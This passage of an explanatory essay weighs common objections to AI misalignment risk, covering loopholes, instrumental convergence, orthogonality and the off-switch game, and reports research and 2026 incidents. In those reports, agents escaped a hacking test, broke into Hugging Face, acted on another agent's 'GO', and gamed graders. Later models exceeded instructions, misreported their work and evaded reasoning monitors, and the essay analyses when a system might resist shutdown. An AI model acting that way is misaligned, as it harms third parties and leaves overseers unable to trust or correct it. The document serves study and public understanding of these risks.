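These worries are much older than language models. Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, also by Russell, quotes Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". People who suggest adding a constraint accept that the purpose may be wrong and try to limit the damage with prohibitions.

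Russell discusses a proposal of this kind from the logician Moshe Vardi. A robot told to fetch coffee might disable its off switch so that nobody can interrupt the task. Vardi's solution is to tell it to fetch the coffee without disabling the switch. Russell replies that the robot could keep the switch working but surround it with a moat full of piranhas. A second rule could ban moats, but the robot could then zap anyone who came near the switch.

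Russell derives what he calls the loophole principle from cases like this. If a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people will generally be unable to write prohibitions that stop it from doing that or something equivalent. He compares the problem to tax law, which governments have been trying to write without loopholes for thousands of years. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares such machines to companies, which can respond to a law by finding a loophole or by breaking it in a way nobody can detect, as with the warehouse's unrecorded injury.

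Russell generalises the loophole principle from examples and does not prove it. The tax comparison also supports the other side a little, because governments still collect most of what they are owed despite the many loopholes in tax law, so an imperfect prohibition can be well worth having. The principle applies fully only to a machine that is much better at finding gaps than people are at closing them. People disagree about whether anyone will build a machine that has this ability and a strong reason to use it.

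In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested prohibitions and penalties on language models. They rebuilt 32 real sets of rules, such as airline ticket conditions and drug patent law, as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. They then trained a model to score well under each set without telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever the model found one, they added a rule against it and continued training. On average, the model rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes that the authorities had later closed.

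The researchers also multiplied the penalties in the scoring by as much as 20. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. For example, under the airline rules, the airline could confiscate the frequent-flyer miles of passengers who bought a cheap ticket to a distant city and got off at the stopover. The model recommended such tickets and advised travellers not to link their frequent-flyer accounts to them. As in the warehouse example, increasing a penalty has little effect if the violation is never recorded.

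Many of the added rules failed because they addressed a symptom and left the mechanism behind it in place. In five longer runs, the model kept finding loopholes through 100 rounds of new rules, and its later plans often kept the old trick while sounding more compliant. But scores generally peaked early, so the added rules may have made the remaining loopholes less rewarding.

The experiment took place in a simulation, where another AI system worked out the consequences of each plan. The models were openly available and weaker than the best commercial systems. Liu and colleagues advise reading their negative results narrowly, because they did not test human reviewers or monitoring after release. Even so, the experiment is a fairly direct test of "just add a constraint", and the constraints mostly slowed the model down.

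### Rules in plain words

The constraints discussed so far have been terms in a score or rules added to one. Unlike Wiener, today's developers can tell a language model in ordinary English not to let workers come to harm, and they can train it on written principles. In one method, a model compares possible answers against the principles, and its judgments determine the rewards for reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a document of such principles, which it calls a constitution.

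This objection is much better than the one about penalties. "Do not let workers come to harm" covers agency staff, long shifts and blocked fire exits without listing them. A model trained on millions of pages about workplaces can infer fairly well what the instruction includes. Nobody has to write a formula for human values, and the model can weigh one principle against another, as a sensible manager would. Stories about robots that take orders literally do seem dated now that a chatbot can explain why the piranha moat would be cheating.

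Written principles therefore reduce two of the difficulties, saying what we mean and covering what we forgot to list. They help much less with measurement, because a grader can reward only what the grader notices. Suppose the grader checks the warehouse's report against the principle. A report of 80 parcels and no injuries looks better than one of 50 parcels and no injuries. If the first is false and the grader can't tell, training rewards the system that broke the principle. The people who judged the robotic hand knew exactly what grasping meant, but they still believed it was grasping the object until they had a better view.

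A model may also learn to recognise the wording of a principle without applying it to outcomes. Liu and colleagues found that a model often refused when asked directly for ways to exploit a set of rules, but almost never refused when asked to maximise a score under the same rules, even though its plans relied on loopholes. Asked to review the loopholes it had found during training, it flagged only 37 per cent as exploitative. These models had not been trained on detailed principles for this kind of work, and such training might help.

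Russell compares getting round a constraint to avoiding tax, which people would not do if they wanted to pay. He therefore proposes machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from people's behaviour. Such a machine would treat orders and prohibitions as evidence of what people want, so it would gain nothing by finding a way round them. Russell acknowledged in 2019 that no working machine could yet discover for itself considerations that matter to people but that its designers had left out.

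People who train models on principles similarly hope that the model will come to care about what the principles protect. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) leaves open whether developers can build AI agents that regard legal rules as duties rather than merely complying outwardly. Developers would also find it hard to tell whether they had succeeded, because agents tend to game the measurements. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that even reliable obedience to the law would be only a minimum standard for safe behaviour, since the law doesn't cover many important choices.

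### When patching is enough

The common form of the objection mistakenly assumes that a system will respect the purpose of a rule added to its objective. Training favours whatever behaviour scores well under the rule as measured. Someone who accepts the warehouse example should therefore not expect a larger penalty to solve the problem by itself.

A more careful sceptic can accept all of this and still expect written principles, attentive graders and repeated corrections to keep AI systems safe enough. Some of the researchers Gates interviewed took roughly this position when they said alignment need not be perfect. The warehouse example doesn't refute this position. A company that inspects its warehouse, talks to its workers and changes the rules every month may have very few injuries, even though its rules always have gaps.

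Whether they are right depends partly on how models behave when their actions aren't graded. A model trained on principles might still follow them, or it might have learned only to satisfy the grader. Researchers have begun to test current models for this kind of reward-seeking, but the results may not hold for more capable models.

Whether patching works also depends on whether people see the failures in time. The researchers could correct the robotic hand because they noticed it hovering and because its failure to grasp anything did no harm. Patching can keep working as long as failures are visible and small enough to survive. It would stop working if a system became so good at passing inspections that the first failure anyone noticed was too large to undo.

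## It has no desires, it would know what we meant, and we can switch it off

People can patch a system only if it allows them to. The politics students did not see this as a problem, because they thought that AI has no desires, that a clever system would understand a request as a sensible person would, and that it would stop when told to. People who accept the misalignment argument agree with parts of all three claims, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears.

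### Goals without desires

Evolution gave humans hunger, fear of death and concern for their reputations, and nobody has put software through anything similar. Even the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to popularise the misalignment argument, warns in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) against reading human motives into machines, as drivers do when they say that a car doesn't want to start. On this view, an artificial mind need not care about its own survival.

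The argument requires only that an AI have goals in the sense that a chess program does, which is much weaker than having desires. The program has no feelings about winning. It works out which positions each move could lead to and picks the move that scores best. If you block its attack, it finds another, and it will give up its queen if that leads to checkmate. You can predict that you will lose even though you can't predict its moves. Saying that the program has the goal of winning just means that it steers towards checkmate and changes course when something gets in the way.

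The students rejected even the claim that AI might act "as if" it had goals, but a chess program already acts that way, whether or not it has an inner life. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" for a related reason. Most people have no urge to file their tax returns, but they do it because not filing would cause trouble for other things they care about. Similarly, a system could avoid being switched off without any urge to survive, because its task requires it to keep running.

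However, no chess program tries to stop people from unplugging it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, point out that such a program has no information about the world beyond its 64-square board. Pulling the plug is not a move in chess, so the program can't take it into account. To resist shutdown, a system would also need a model of the world that includes people switching it off, and some action that makes this less likely. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about computers and off switches, and an agent with access to email or a company's servers has many possible actions. This doesn't show that the agent would use them to stay on, but it lacks the ignorance that makes the chess program harmless.

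### A system that waits for a prompt

The students' stronger point was that a system that does nothing until someone types a prompt has no initiative, and so could not persist when people opposed it.

Newcomers are right that the model itself receives text, produces text and stops. An agent, however, is a model inside a loop. Ordinary software sends the model a task, carries out the action the model chooses, such as running a test, and sends the result back as the next prompt. The loop continues until the model outputs that the task is finished or something interrupts it. One prompt from a person can set off hundreds of steps, and the software can also start the loop on a schedule or when an email arrives. A chess program also waits for its opponent before every move, but it pursues checkmate throughout the game.

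How much reason an agent has to persist depends on its task. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent doesn't need a survival instinct to have such a reason, because if its goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown means achieving less of it. A chatbot that has just named the capital of Peru loses nothing when someone closes the window, but an agent told to keep a website running all year would fail at its task if someone switched it off in March.

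The students can still reasonably reply that developers can give agents short tasks and a time limit. An agent whose reason for continuing ends with the task is much less worrying than one with a lasting ambition. A goal can outlast a task only if something carries over, such as notes the agent saves or a tendency that training has built into the weights. Such a tendency needs no memory. A reward-seeking model would try to please its grader in every conversation, much as a chess program tries to win every game without remembering earlier ones.

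It is unclear how far language models have stable goals of this sort, rather than habits that vary with the prompt. Much of the theory treats an AI system as something that calculates the value of each option and picks the one with the highest value. Neth (2025) uses this theory in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* but accepts that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to it.

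### Whether most goals favour staying on

The claim of instrumental convergence goes further than the website example. Bostrom argues that some sub-goals, such as surviving, gaining resources and keeping one's present goals, would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

A simple count shows why this might be true. Suppose that shutting down leads to one permanent outcome, while staying on lets a system reach any of nine others. If the system's goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, shutdown will come first one time in ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general theorems of this kind, which Thorstad examines. In their models, a state that leads only to itself cuts off every other option, and for most possible goals the best plan avoids it.

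Training does not choose goals at random, though. A later theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, allows for training but assumes that a system is equally likely to learn any goal that would have led to perfect performance during training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects with the example of a person who finds someone's pet albino snake unattended. The person could steal it, kill it, frighten children with it or walk away. These options are not equally likely, because the person has learned what theft and cruelty are. Language models also learn general features of situations, and one that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar situations may well honour them in new ones.

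This is a good objection to the theorem, but it holds only if the system has learned the right feature. The game-playing agent that always went to the coin's usual spot had also learned a general rule from its training, but the wrong one.

Even if an agent's goals were chosen at random, it is disputed whether it would try to survive. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out which choices such goals would favour. *The Veto Variable* reports that Gallow found a bias towards preserving one's desires and keeping options open, but concluded that we should not think an agent more likely than not to promote its own survival. The paper responds by pointing to goals that take time. That response seems right for most of the work people give agents, since an agent usually has to be running to do its job. It is weaker for goals that someone else could finish, or that matter less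 to the agent than doing as it is told.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it helps us predict much. We often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know its goals. For example, a million pounds is more useful than a seat in parliament only for some purposes. The claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would serve almost any purpose. If Tarsney is right, instrumental convergence is a poor guide to how a modest system will behave, but a better one for a very powerful system.

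Sharadin adds in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that these arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Gaining control of a power station might raise an agent's chance of winning a chess game by one in a billion, but it is not obvious that such a small increase gives the agent a reason to do it.

An agent could also avoid shutdown without disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else. Thorstad replies that their argument would support a prediction of catastrophe only if agents regarded disempowering all of humanity as necessary for staying on. An agent might instead ignore a shutdown message or copy itself. Agents can also have several goals, and staying on may help with one but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. Many goals would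 also suffer badly in a catastrophe. For example, the warehouse system from the previous section could ship no parcels if there were no customers left.

Instrumental convergence is therefore a reason to expect systems with long-term goals to resist shutdown to some degree, unless training has given them a stronger reason to comply. We cannot infer from it how strong the resistance will be.

### Knowing what someone meant and acting on it

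The students' second reply was that a system clever enough to extract the iron from human blood would know that nobody had asked it to. They were surely right, since a system that misunderstood its instructions so badly would probably misunderstand many other things and achieve little.

The paperclip story doesn't depend on the system misunderstanding its instructions. A tax adviser may know exactly what lawmakers intended and still help a client avoid the tax. Knowing their intention even helps, because the adviser can tell where the lawmakers are likely to look. Similarly, a system that knows what people meant can predict what would please or horrify them, but whether it does what they meant depends on what its training has disposed it to do.

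An obvious response is to make "do what we mean" the goal. But the older debates mostly imagined an AI programmed by hand, and its programmers would have to write that goal while the system was still too simple to understand such a phrase. If they wrote it badly, the system would not correct the mistake when it became more intelligent. A paperclip maximiser might eventually understand its makers' regret better than they did, but it would still try to make as many paperclips as possible.

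Language models have largely reversed this order, since they learn what people mean by their words before post-training shapes how they behave. This makes the original timing problem much weaker, and newcomers who find the paperclip story dated are partly right. But graders can still make mistakes, and a model that understands people well is also better at producing answers that only look right.

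### Whether intelligence leads to good aims

Some of the students may have been confident because they believed that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover what is right and do it. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, we cannot count on this, because "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, which is narrower than wisdom. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. We may well call him irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning. Bostrom also allows for exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a system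 that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't imply that a system with terrible goals is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses people who worry about AI of inferring that such systems are likely from the claim that they are possible. The complaint is fair when someone cites orthogonality as evidence that AI will be hostile. The thesis does answer people who think a highly intelligent machine is bound to be good, but people who don't believe that need to know which goals training tends to produce.

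Some people reject even the claim about possibility. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues from moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, which it considers about 85 per cent likely to be correct. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that moral realism isn't enough. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover the moral facts, and discovering them would have to make it act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. If the first has an 85 per cent chance of being true, and each of the others has an even chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 21 per cent.

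Even a machine that obeyed the true morality might not be good for people. Bostrom has considered the possibility that the true morality demands as much pleasure as possible. The machine might then replace us with something that produces pleasure more efficiently than human brains do.

Müller and Cannon have a different objection, which doesn't require proof that morality is objective. They argue that the usual case for extinction risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligent system would escape our control is about general intelligence, like a human's but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal. A chess program has plenty of instrumental intelligence, but it can't threaten anyone because it can't think beyond the board. A person playing chess can think about more than winning. An adult playing with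 a small child, for example, may decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win.

Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. According to the standard story, it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently couldn't work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. They consider this limit arbitrary, because a system that can look beyond the game and see that its off switch matters should also be able to question its goal, as people sometimes do.

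Häggström answers that the system could certainly consider the question, but would need some standard for judging the answer. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, so it would nearly always keep its present one. There are odd exceptions, such as a stronger AI threatening to destroy every paperclip if the maximiser keeps its goal and promising a huge number of them if it changes. Häggström admits that this reply is partly circular, since it assumes that a system can have a fixed final goal.

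Other philosophers, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), dispute that assumption in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that being good at achieving one's goals does not require keeping them. An agent that gave up the goal of making paperclips and adopted the goal of protecting ecosystems would not be failing at any goal it still had. This makes it more plausible that an advanced system's goals would change, but gives no reason to expect them to change for the better. When people revise their goals for the better, they usually draw on sympathy, shame or something else they already care about.

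Müller and Cannon accept that a powerful system with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly, and the four-step argument depends on little more than that.

### Human writing and human aims

The best modern reason for optimism is that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing rather than starting from an arbitrary goal. In that writing, people explain themselves, apologise, argue about fairness and look after one another, so a model trained on it may pick up human aims along with human concepts.

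Bostrom anticipated something similar in 2012. He suggested that one way to predict how an artificial mind will behave is to make it from a human template, such as a detailed copy of a brain, so that it inherits the person's motives. He added that copying or later improvements could corrupt those motives. A language model is much further from a person than a copied brain would be, but both points seem to apply to it, because pre-training supplies a human template of a kind and post-training then alters it.

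Kestin put a more cautious version of this point to Soares at Harvard. Kestin and Soares describe it as the idea that models trained on human data may be better placed to interpret human goals and values. This is a claim about understanding, so it could be true of a model that used its understanding to manipulate people. The more hopeful claim is that a model that learns to continue human writing also becomes disposed to act as a decent person would.

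The hopeful claim has some merit. When a model writes in the voice of a conscientious assistant, it has to do what such an assistant would do, and if it does this reliably across many situations, it is hard to say what more we should ask of it. But human writing is also full of liars, tyrants and schemers who cling to power, and a model learns to continue those stories too. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards whatever scores well, and the more of it developers do, the less the original template may matter. The loophole experiment gives reason to worry about this, because models exploited rules once they had a score to maximise. Researchers can test by experiment how far training can change a model's dispositions.

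### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing spoke of keeping machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Most people have the same thought, and about a third of Field's experts agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. This view is a sensible default because AI systems run on hardware that people own and can unplug.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot aims to benefit a human and is considering an action, such as booking a hotel or rerouting a lorry, but it isn't sure whether the action would help. It has three choices: disable the switch and act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the switch.

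Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot can then compare its options:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if the human knows which case it is and stops the action only when it is harmful.

Deferring is the robot's best option. Compared with switching itself off, deferring gives it a chance to do good, which is worth 6 here. Compared with acting at once, deferring avoids the risk of doing harm, which is worth 8. The robot's incentive to defer is the smaller of these two amounts. In general, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always decides correctly, this incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot's beliefs allow for both good and harm. The robot therefore leaves the switch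 alone without a rule against touching it, because the human's decision provides information about whether acting would do good or harm.

The result changes if the robot is certain and the human makes mistakes. If the robot is sure that the action is worth +10, and the human wrongly stops it one time in ten, deferring is worth 9 on average and acting is worth 10. The robot then does better by disabling the switch, even though it is trying to help.

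Real cases fall in between. The next table shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident. In the last column, the human makes the wrong decision one time in ten, whether the action is good or harmful.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a human who is always right | Defer to a human who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
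| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the human is imperfect, the robot should defer until it is about 95 per cent confident and then act. Neth gives an example in which the margin is much smaller. An assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel that could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to its client, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. The assistant does better to book without asking if the client's answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, and people mishear, change their minds and deceive themselves more often than that.

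A system is sometimes right to override a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But a system that is wrongly confident in its own judgement might treat competent adults like toddlers. As Neth points out, the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, but they now have to give the system the right degree of doubt about those preferences, which may be just as hard.

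*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a trade-off in adding doubt: a robot that is too certain has less reason to accept correction from a fallible human, but one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that, when the human is fallible, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

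Another assumption is that the human knows enough to judge the action. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the AI has information that the human lacks, and even an AI helping a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. In some cases, letting the two communicate a limited amount makes the AI defer even less.

The largest assumption, made before any of the calculations, is that the robot in the game is trying to benefit the human and treats the human's decision as evidence about how to do so. A system that aims for a high score or a large number of paperclips would learn nothing relevant from someone reaching for the switch, except that it was about to fail. The game is therefore a proposal for how to design a machine that accepts correction. It is no reason for confidence about a system whose training gave it some other aim.

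### What a request to stop can change

Thorstad thinks this leaves out how much an AI could learn from being asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds in the street than leave it, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference changes once its owner has spoken. Formal arguments that agents will resist shutdown often describe only the preferences an agent has before anyone has asked it to stop.

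The off-switch game shows how a request to stop might work. Suppose a robot is 99 per cent confident in an action, but several engineers urgently tell it to stop and their alarm lowers its confidence to 60 per cent. The value of acting falls from 9.7 to −2, so the robot should switch itself off. A system could be imperfectly aligned in many ways and still respond like this. Thorstad makes a similar point about his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him.

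This is a serious challenge to anyone who moves directly from "not perfectly aligned" to "would resist shutdown during a catastrophe". But it still requires the system to give human welfare or wishes enough weight to outweigh its task. Dogs have been bred for this for thousands of years, and we can also see what a dog has in its mouth. Researchers have begun to test how current models respond to requests to stop, though no test can safely reproduce the catastrophic situations that matter most.

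Developers could also try to make systems indifferent to how long they run. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in a simple game, where pressing a button made the game longer. The agents learned to choose the short and long games about equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either. Such an agent has no reason to try to prolong its run. But it would still choose the short game half the time even if the long one offered a thousand times as many coins, which would be a serious loss in most real jobs. Thorstad argues that we need better evidence of how likely systems are to resist shutdown before deciding whether to accept that loss.

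### When nobody wants to press the switch

An off switch can also fail when the AI doesn't resist being switched off. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system allocate beds, order medicines and plan shifts for five years, and gradually stops employing the people who used to do this work. Then an engineer finds signs that the system has been hiding its mistakes. Switching it off would cause confusion on every ward by the evening, and the evidence against it is still uncertain. The managers would probably ask for another week of investigation, which might be the right decision.

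Copies also make a system hard to switch off. Bostrom notes that software can easily copy itself exactly, so its survival doesn't depend much on any one machine. A company that runs the same model for thousands of customers can't stop it everywhere without interrupting all of them, and if someone else has a copy of the weights, the company can't stop that copy at all.

The hospital could prepare by keeping staff who know how to do the work, maintaining a simpler backup system and practising the change-over once or twice a year, as it would for a power cut. This would make the students' confidence in the off switch much more reasonable. But it would cost money every year, even when the AI worked well, and a hospital under financial pressure might cut the practice runs first.

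## What AI systems have done

The politics students also claimed that AI only does what people tell it to do and that it is not improving quickly. Either claim, if true, would make the off switch more dependable. People could easily control a system that never went beyond its instructions, and they would have plenty of time to prepare if AI changed as slowly as the iPhone. By late 2026 there was much evidence about both claims.

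### Whose wishes a model follows

A model in training has users who make requests, a developer with its own intentions, and a grader that sets the rewards. All three usually favour the same behaviour, so a model that aims to help users will write the same code as one that aims to score well with the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two models apart.

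The team, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of a single reinforcement learning run. These versions had no safety training, so none of them was the o3 that the public used. The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about an imaginary world where the grader and another party prefer opposite things. In one such world, the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leaders want double ones.
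2. They trained one copy of o3 on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the results. If each copy tended to use whichever style its documents linked to the grader, the grader's preference was carrying more weight.

The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might have recognised this as a test. They also needed two parties with opposed preferences. In early trials with only one party, models inferred that everyone else shared its preference, so a model that copied the grader's style might still have been trying to please users.

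On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. When the conflict was between two of those three instead, the results changed much less during training. The trend toward siding with the grader was clear on short programming problems but mixed on some other tasks.

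Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and finishing the job. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leaders as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
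|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended much more than the earlier version's on the grader described in its documents. A developer who tested both versions only with documents describing a grader that rewards honesty would have missed this. They would have seen broken promises fall from 24 to 9 per cent and concluded that training had improved the model. The false documents didn't teach the model to break promises, because it had done so about as often before the researchers added them. The pattern was the same in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

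If a reward counts as a kind of instruction, as a student might argue, then the model was still doing what people told it. But so is almost any trained system, whatever it does, so the claim is no longer reassuring. The model made the promise its supervisor asked for, and the later version usually broke it if it had learned that the grader would approve.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. The test, ExploitGym, requires a model to find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) explains that it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests and had left out the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the most they could do. The test gave them no direct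 access to the internet.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Many copies ran at once, each a separate agent with its own task. The agents found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its servers and obtained some private data. Agents also gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers.

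Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. OpenAI then deactivated the research model. The incident did not affect OpenAI's products or customer data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) examines why this happened. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour separately. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. As agents spent more effort on reasoning, some tried increasingly risky approaches.

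Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden answer by cheating. They kept working because they had read about the test online and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra work did not raise their scores. This looks much like the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured, except that nobody had planted documents about the grader.

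### Whether OpenAI told it to hack

The students said that OpenAI told a model to hack and it hacked, which is partly true. The test called for complex attacks, OpenAI had deliberately made the models less reluctant to carry them out, and some of the tasks may have had no legitimate solution. So the incident is poor evidence of what ChatGPT would do if someone asked it for help with an essay.

But the task was to attack one piece of software inside a closed environment. Professional security testers agree beforehand on which systems they may attack. If a bank hired a tester to examine its website, and the tester broke into another company to steal a colleague's notes, few people would accept the excuse that the bank had asked for hacking.

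Some of the agents drew the same distinction in their written reasoning. One wrote, "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF", where HF stands for Hugging Face. Another called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Others refused to take part, one of them calling the activity "clearly unethical". Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what causes a model's actions, but these notes are strong evidence that the limits of the task were clear enough for some models to recognise.

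The agent that wrote about the "exploit target" paused. Then another AI agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. In a sense it was doing what it was told, but the other agent had no authority to give the order. The students had expected capable systems to be prompted by thoughtful people following careful procedures.

The instructor suspected that the students would have been more impressed if the model had broken out during a physics exam. OpenAI found a somewhat similar case when it reviewed its training records. An agent assigned to recreate a software package exploited a flaw in the testing system to reach the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. Its reasoning included the question of whether this was allowed, followed by "We just need solve. Fine."

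The unauthorised messages also began during training, about two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, such messages became more common, as did attempts to find hidden files or probe the limits of the testing system. Training then rewarded some of the cheating. This is the second step of the misalignment argument, in which systems find ways to score well that nobody intended.

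The students had a stronger case about responsibility. An internal team at OpenAI had seen unauthorised messages and internet use in late May, but the people who dealt with a security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was. OpenAI also had software to monitor models' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The comparison with a car maker that sells faulty brakes is reasonable, because OpenAI chose the test conditions and missed the warnings.

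The comparison to bad brakes describes the agents' behaviour less well, because brakes don't look for another way to fail after a mechanic has repaired them. When OpenAI's security team closed off the agents' routes in early July, the agents found new ones within days.

The incident also fell far short of the catastrophe in the misalignment argument. The agents were trying to pass a test, they often got in each other's way, and the activity ended once people understood what was happening. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes an agent trying to stay switched on for its own sake. A person can accept every detail of the incident and still doubt that AI systems would seek power over humanity.

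### Three later models

OpenAI used the July incident to build a test of whether a model stays within its limits when it faces a difficult or impossible task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, overstepped in 48 per cent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout its training, from the choice of data to the grading of answers. Engineers who expect developers to notice faults and fix them can fairly point to this result.

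The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its system for writing software. OpenAI cancelled the release in late September. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that tests had found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

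Both sides can cite this episode. Testing worked, because OpenAI caught the problem before releasing the model to the public and gave up a planned product as a result. But OpenAI had still built a less obedient successor to GPT-6 Astra without intending to. A repaired line of code normally carries over to the next version of a program, but good behaviour in a model carries over less reliably because the next round of training can change it.

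OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, the newer model more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex greatly reduced these omissions.

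OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model's safety, found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, discussed these findings. If a model behaves well partly because it has recognised a test, a good score is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. This doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra's perfect result was misleading, but it is a reason not to rely on a single test.

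### Staged tests and ordinary defects

People who use these models every day mostly see them follow instructions, and the evidence of misbehaviour does not contradict that. After the incident, OpenAI found that the rate at which a model attacked computer systems during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

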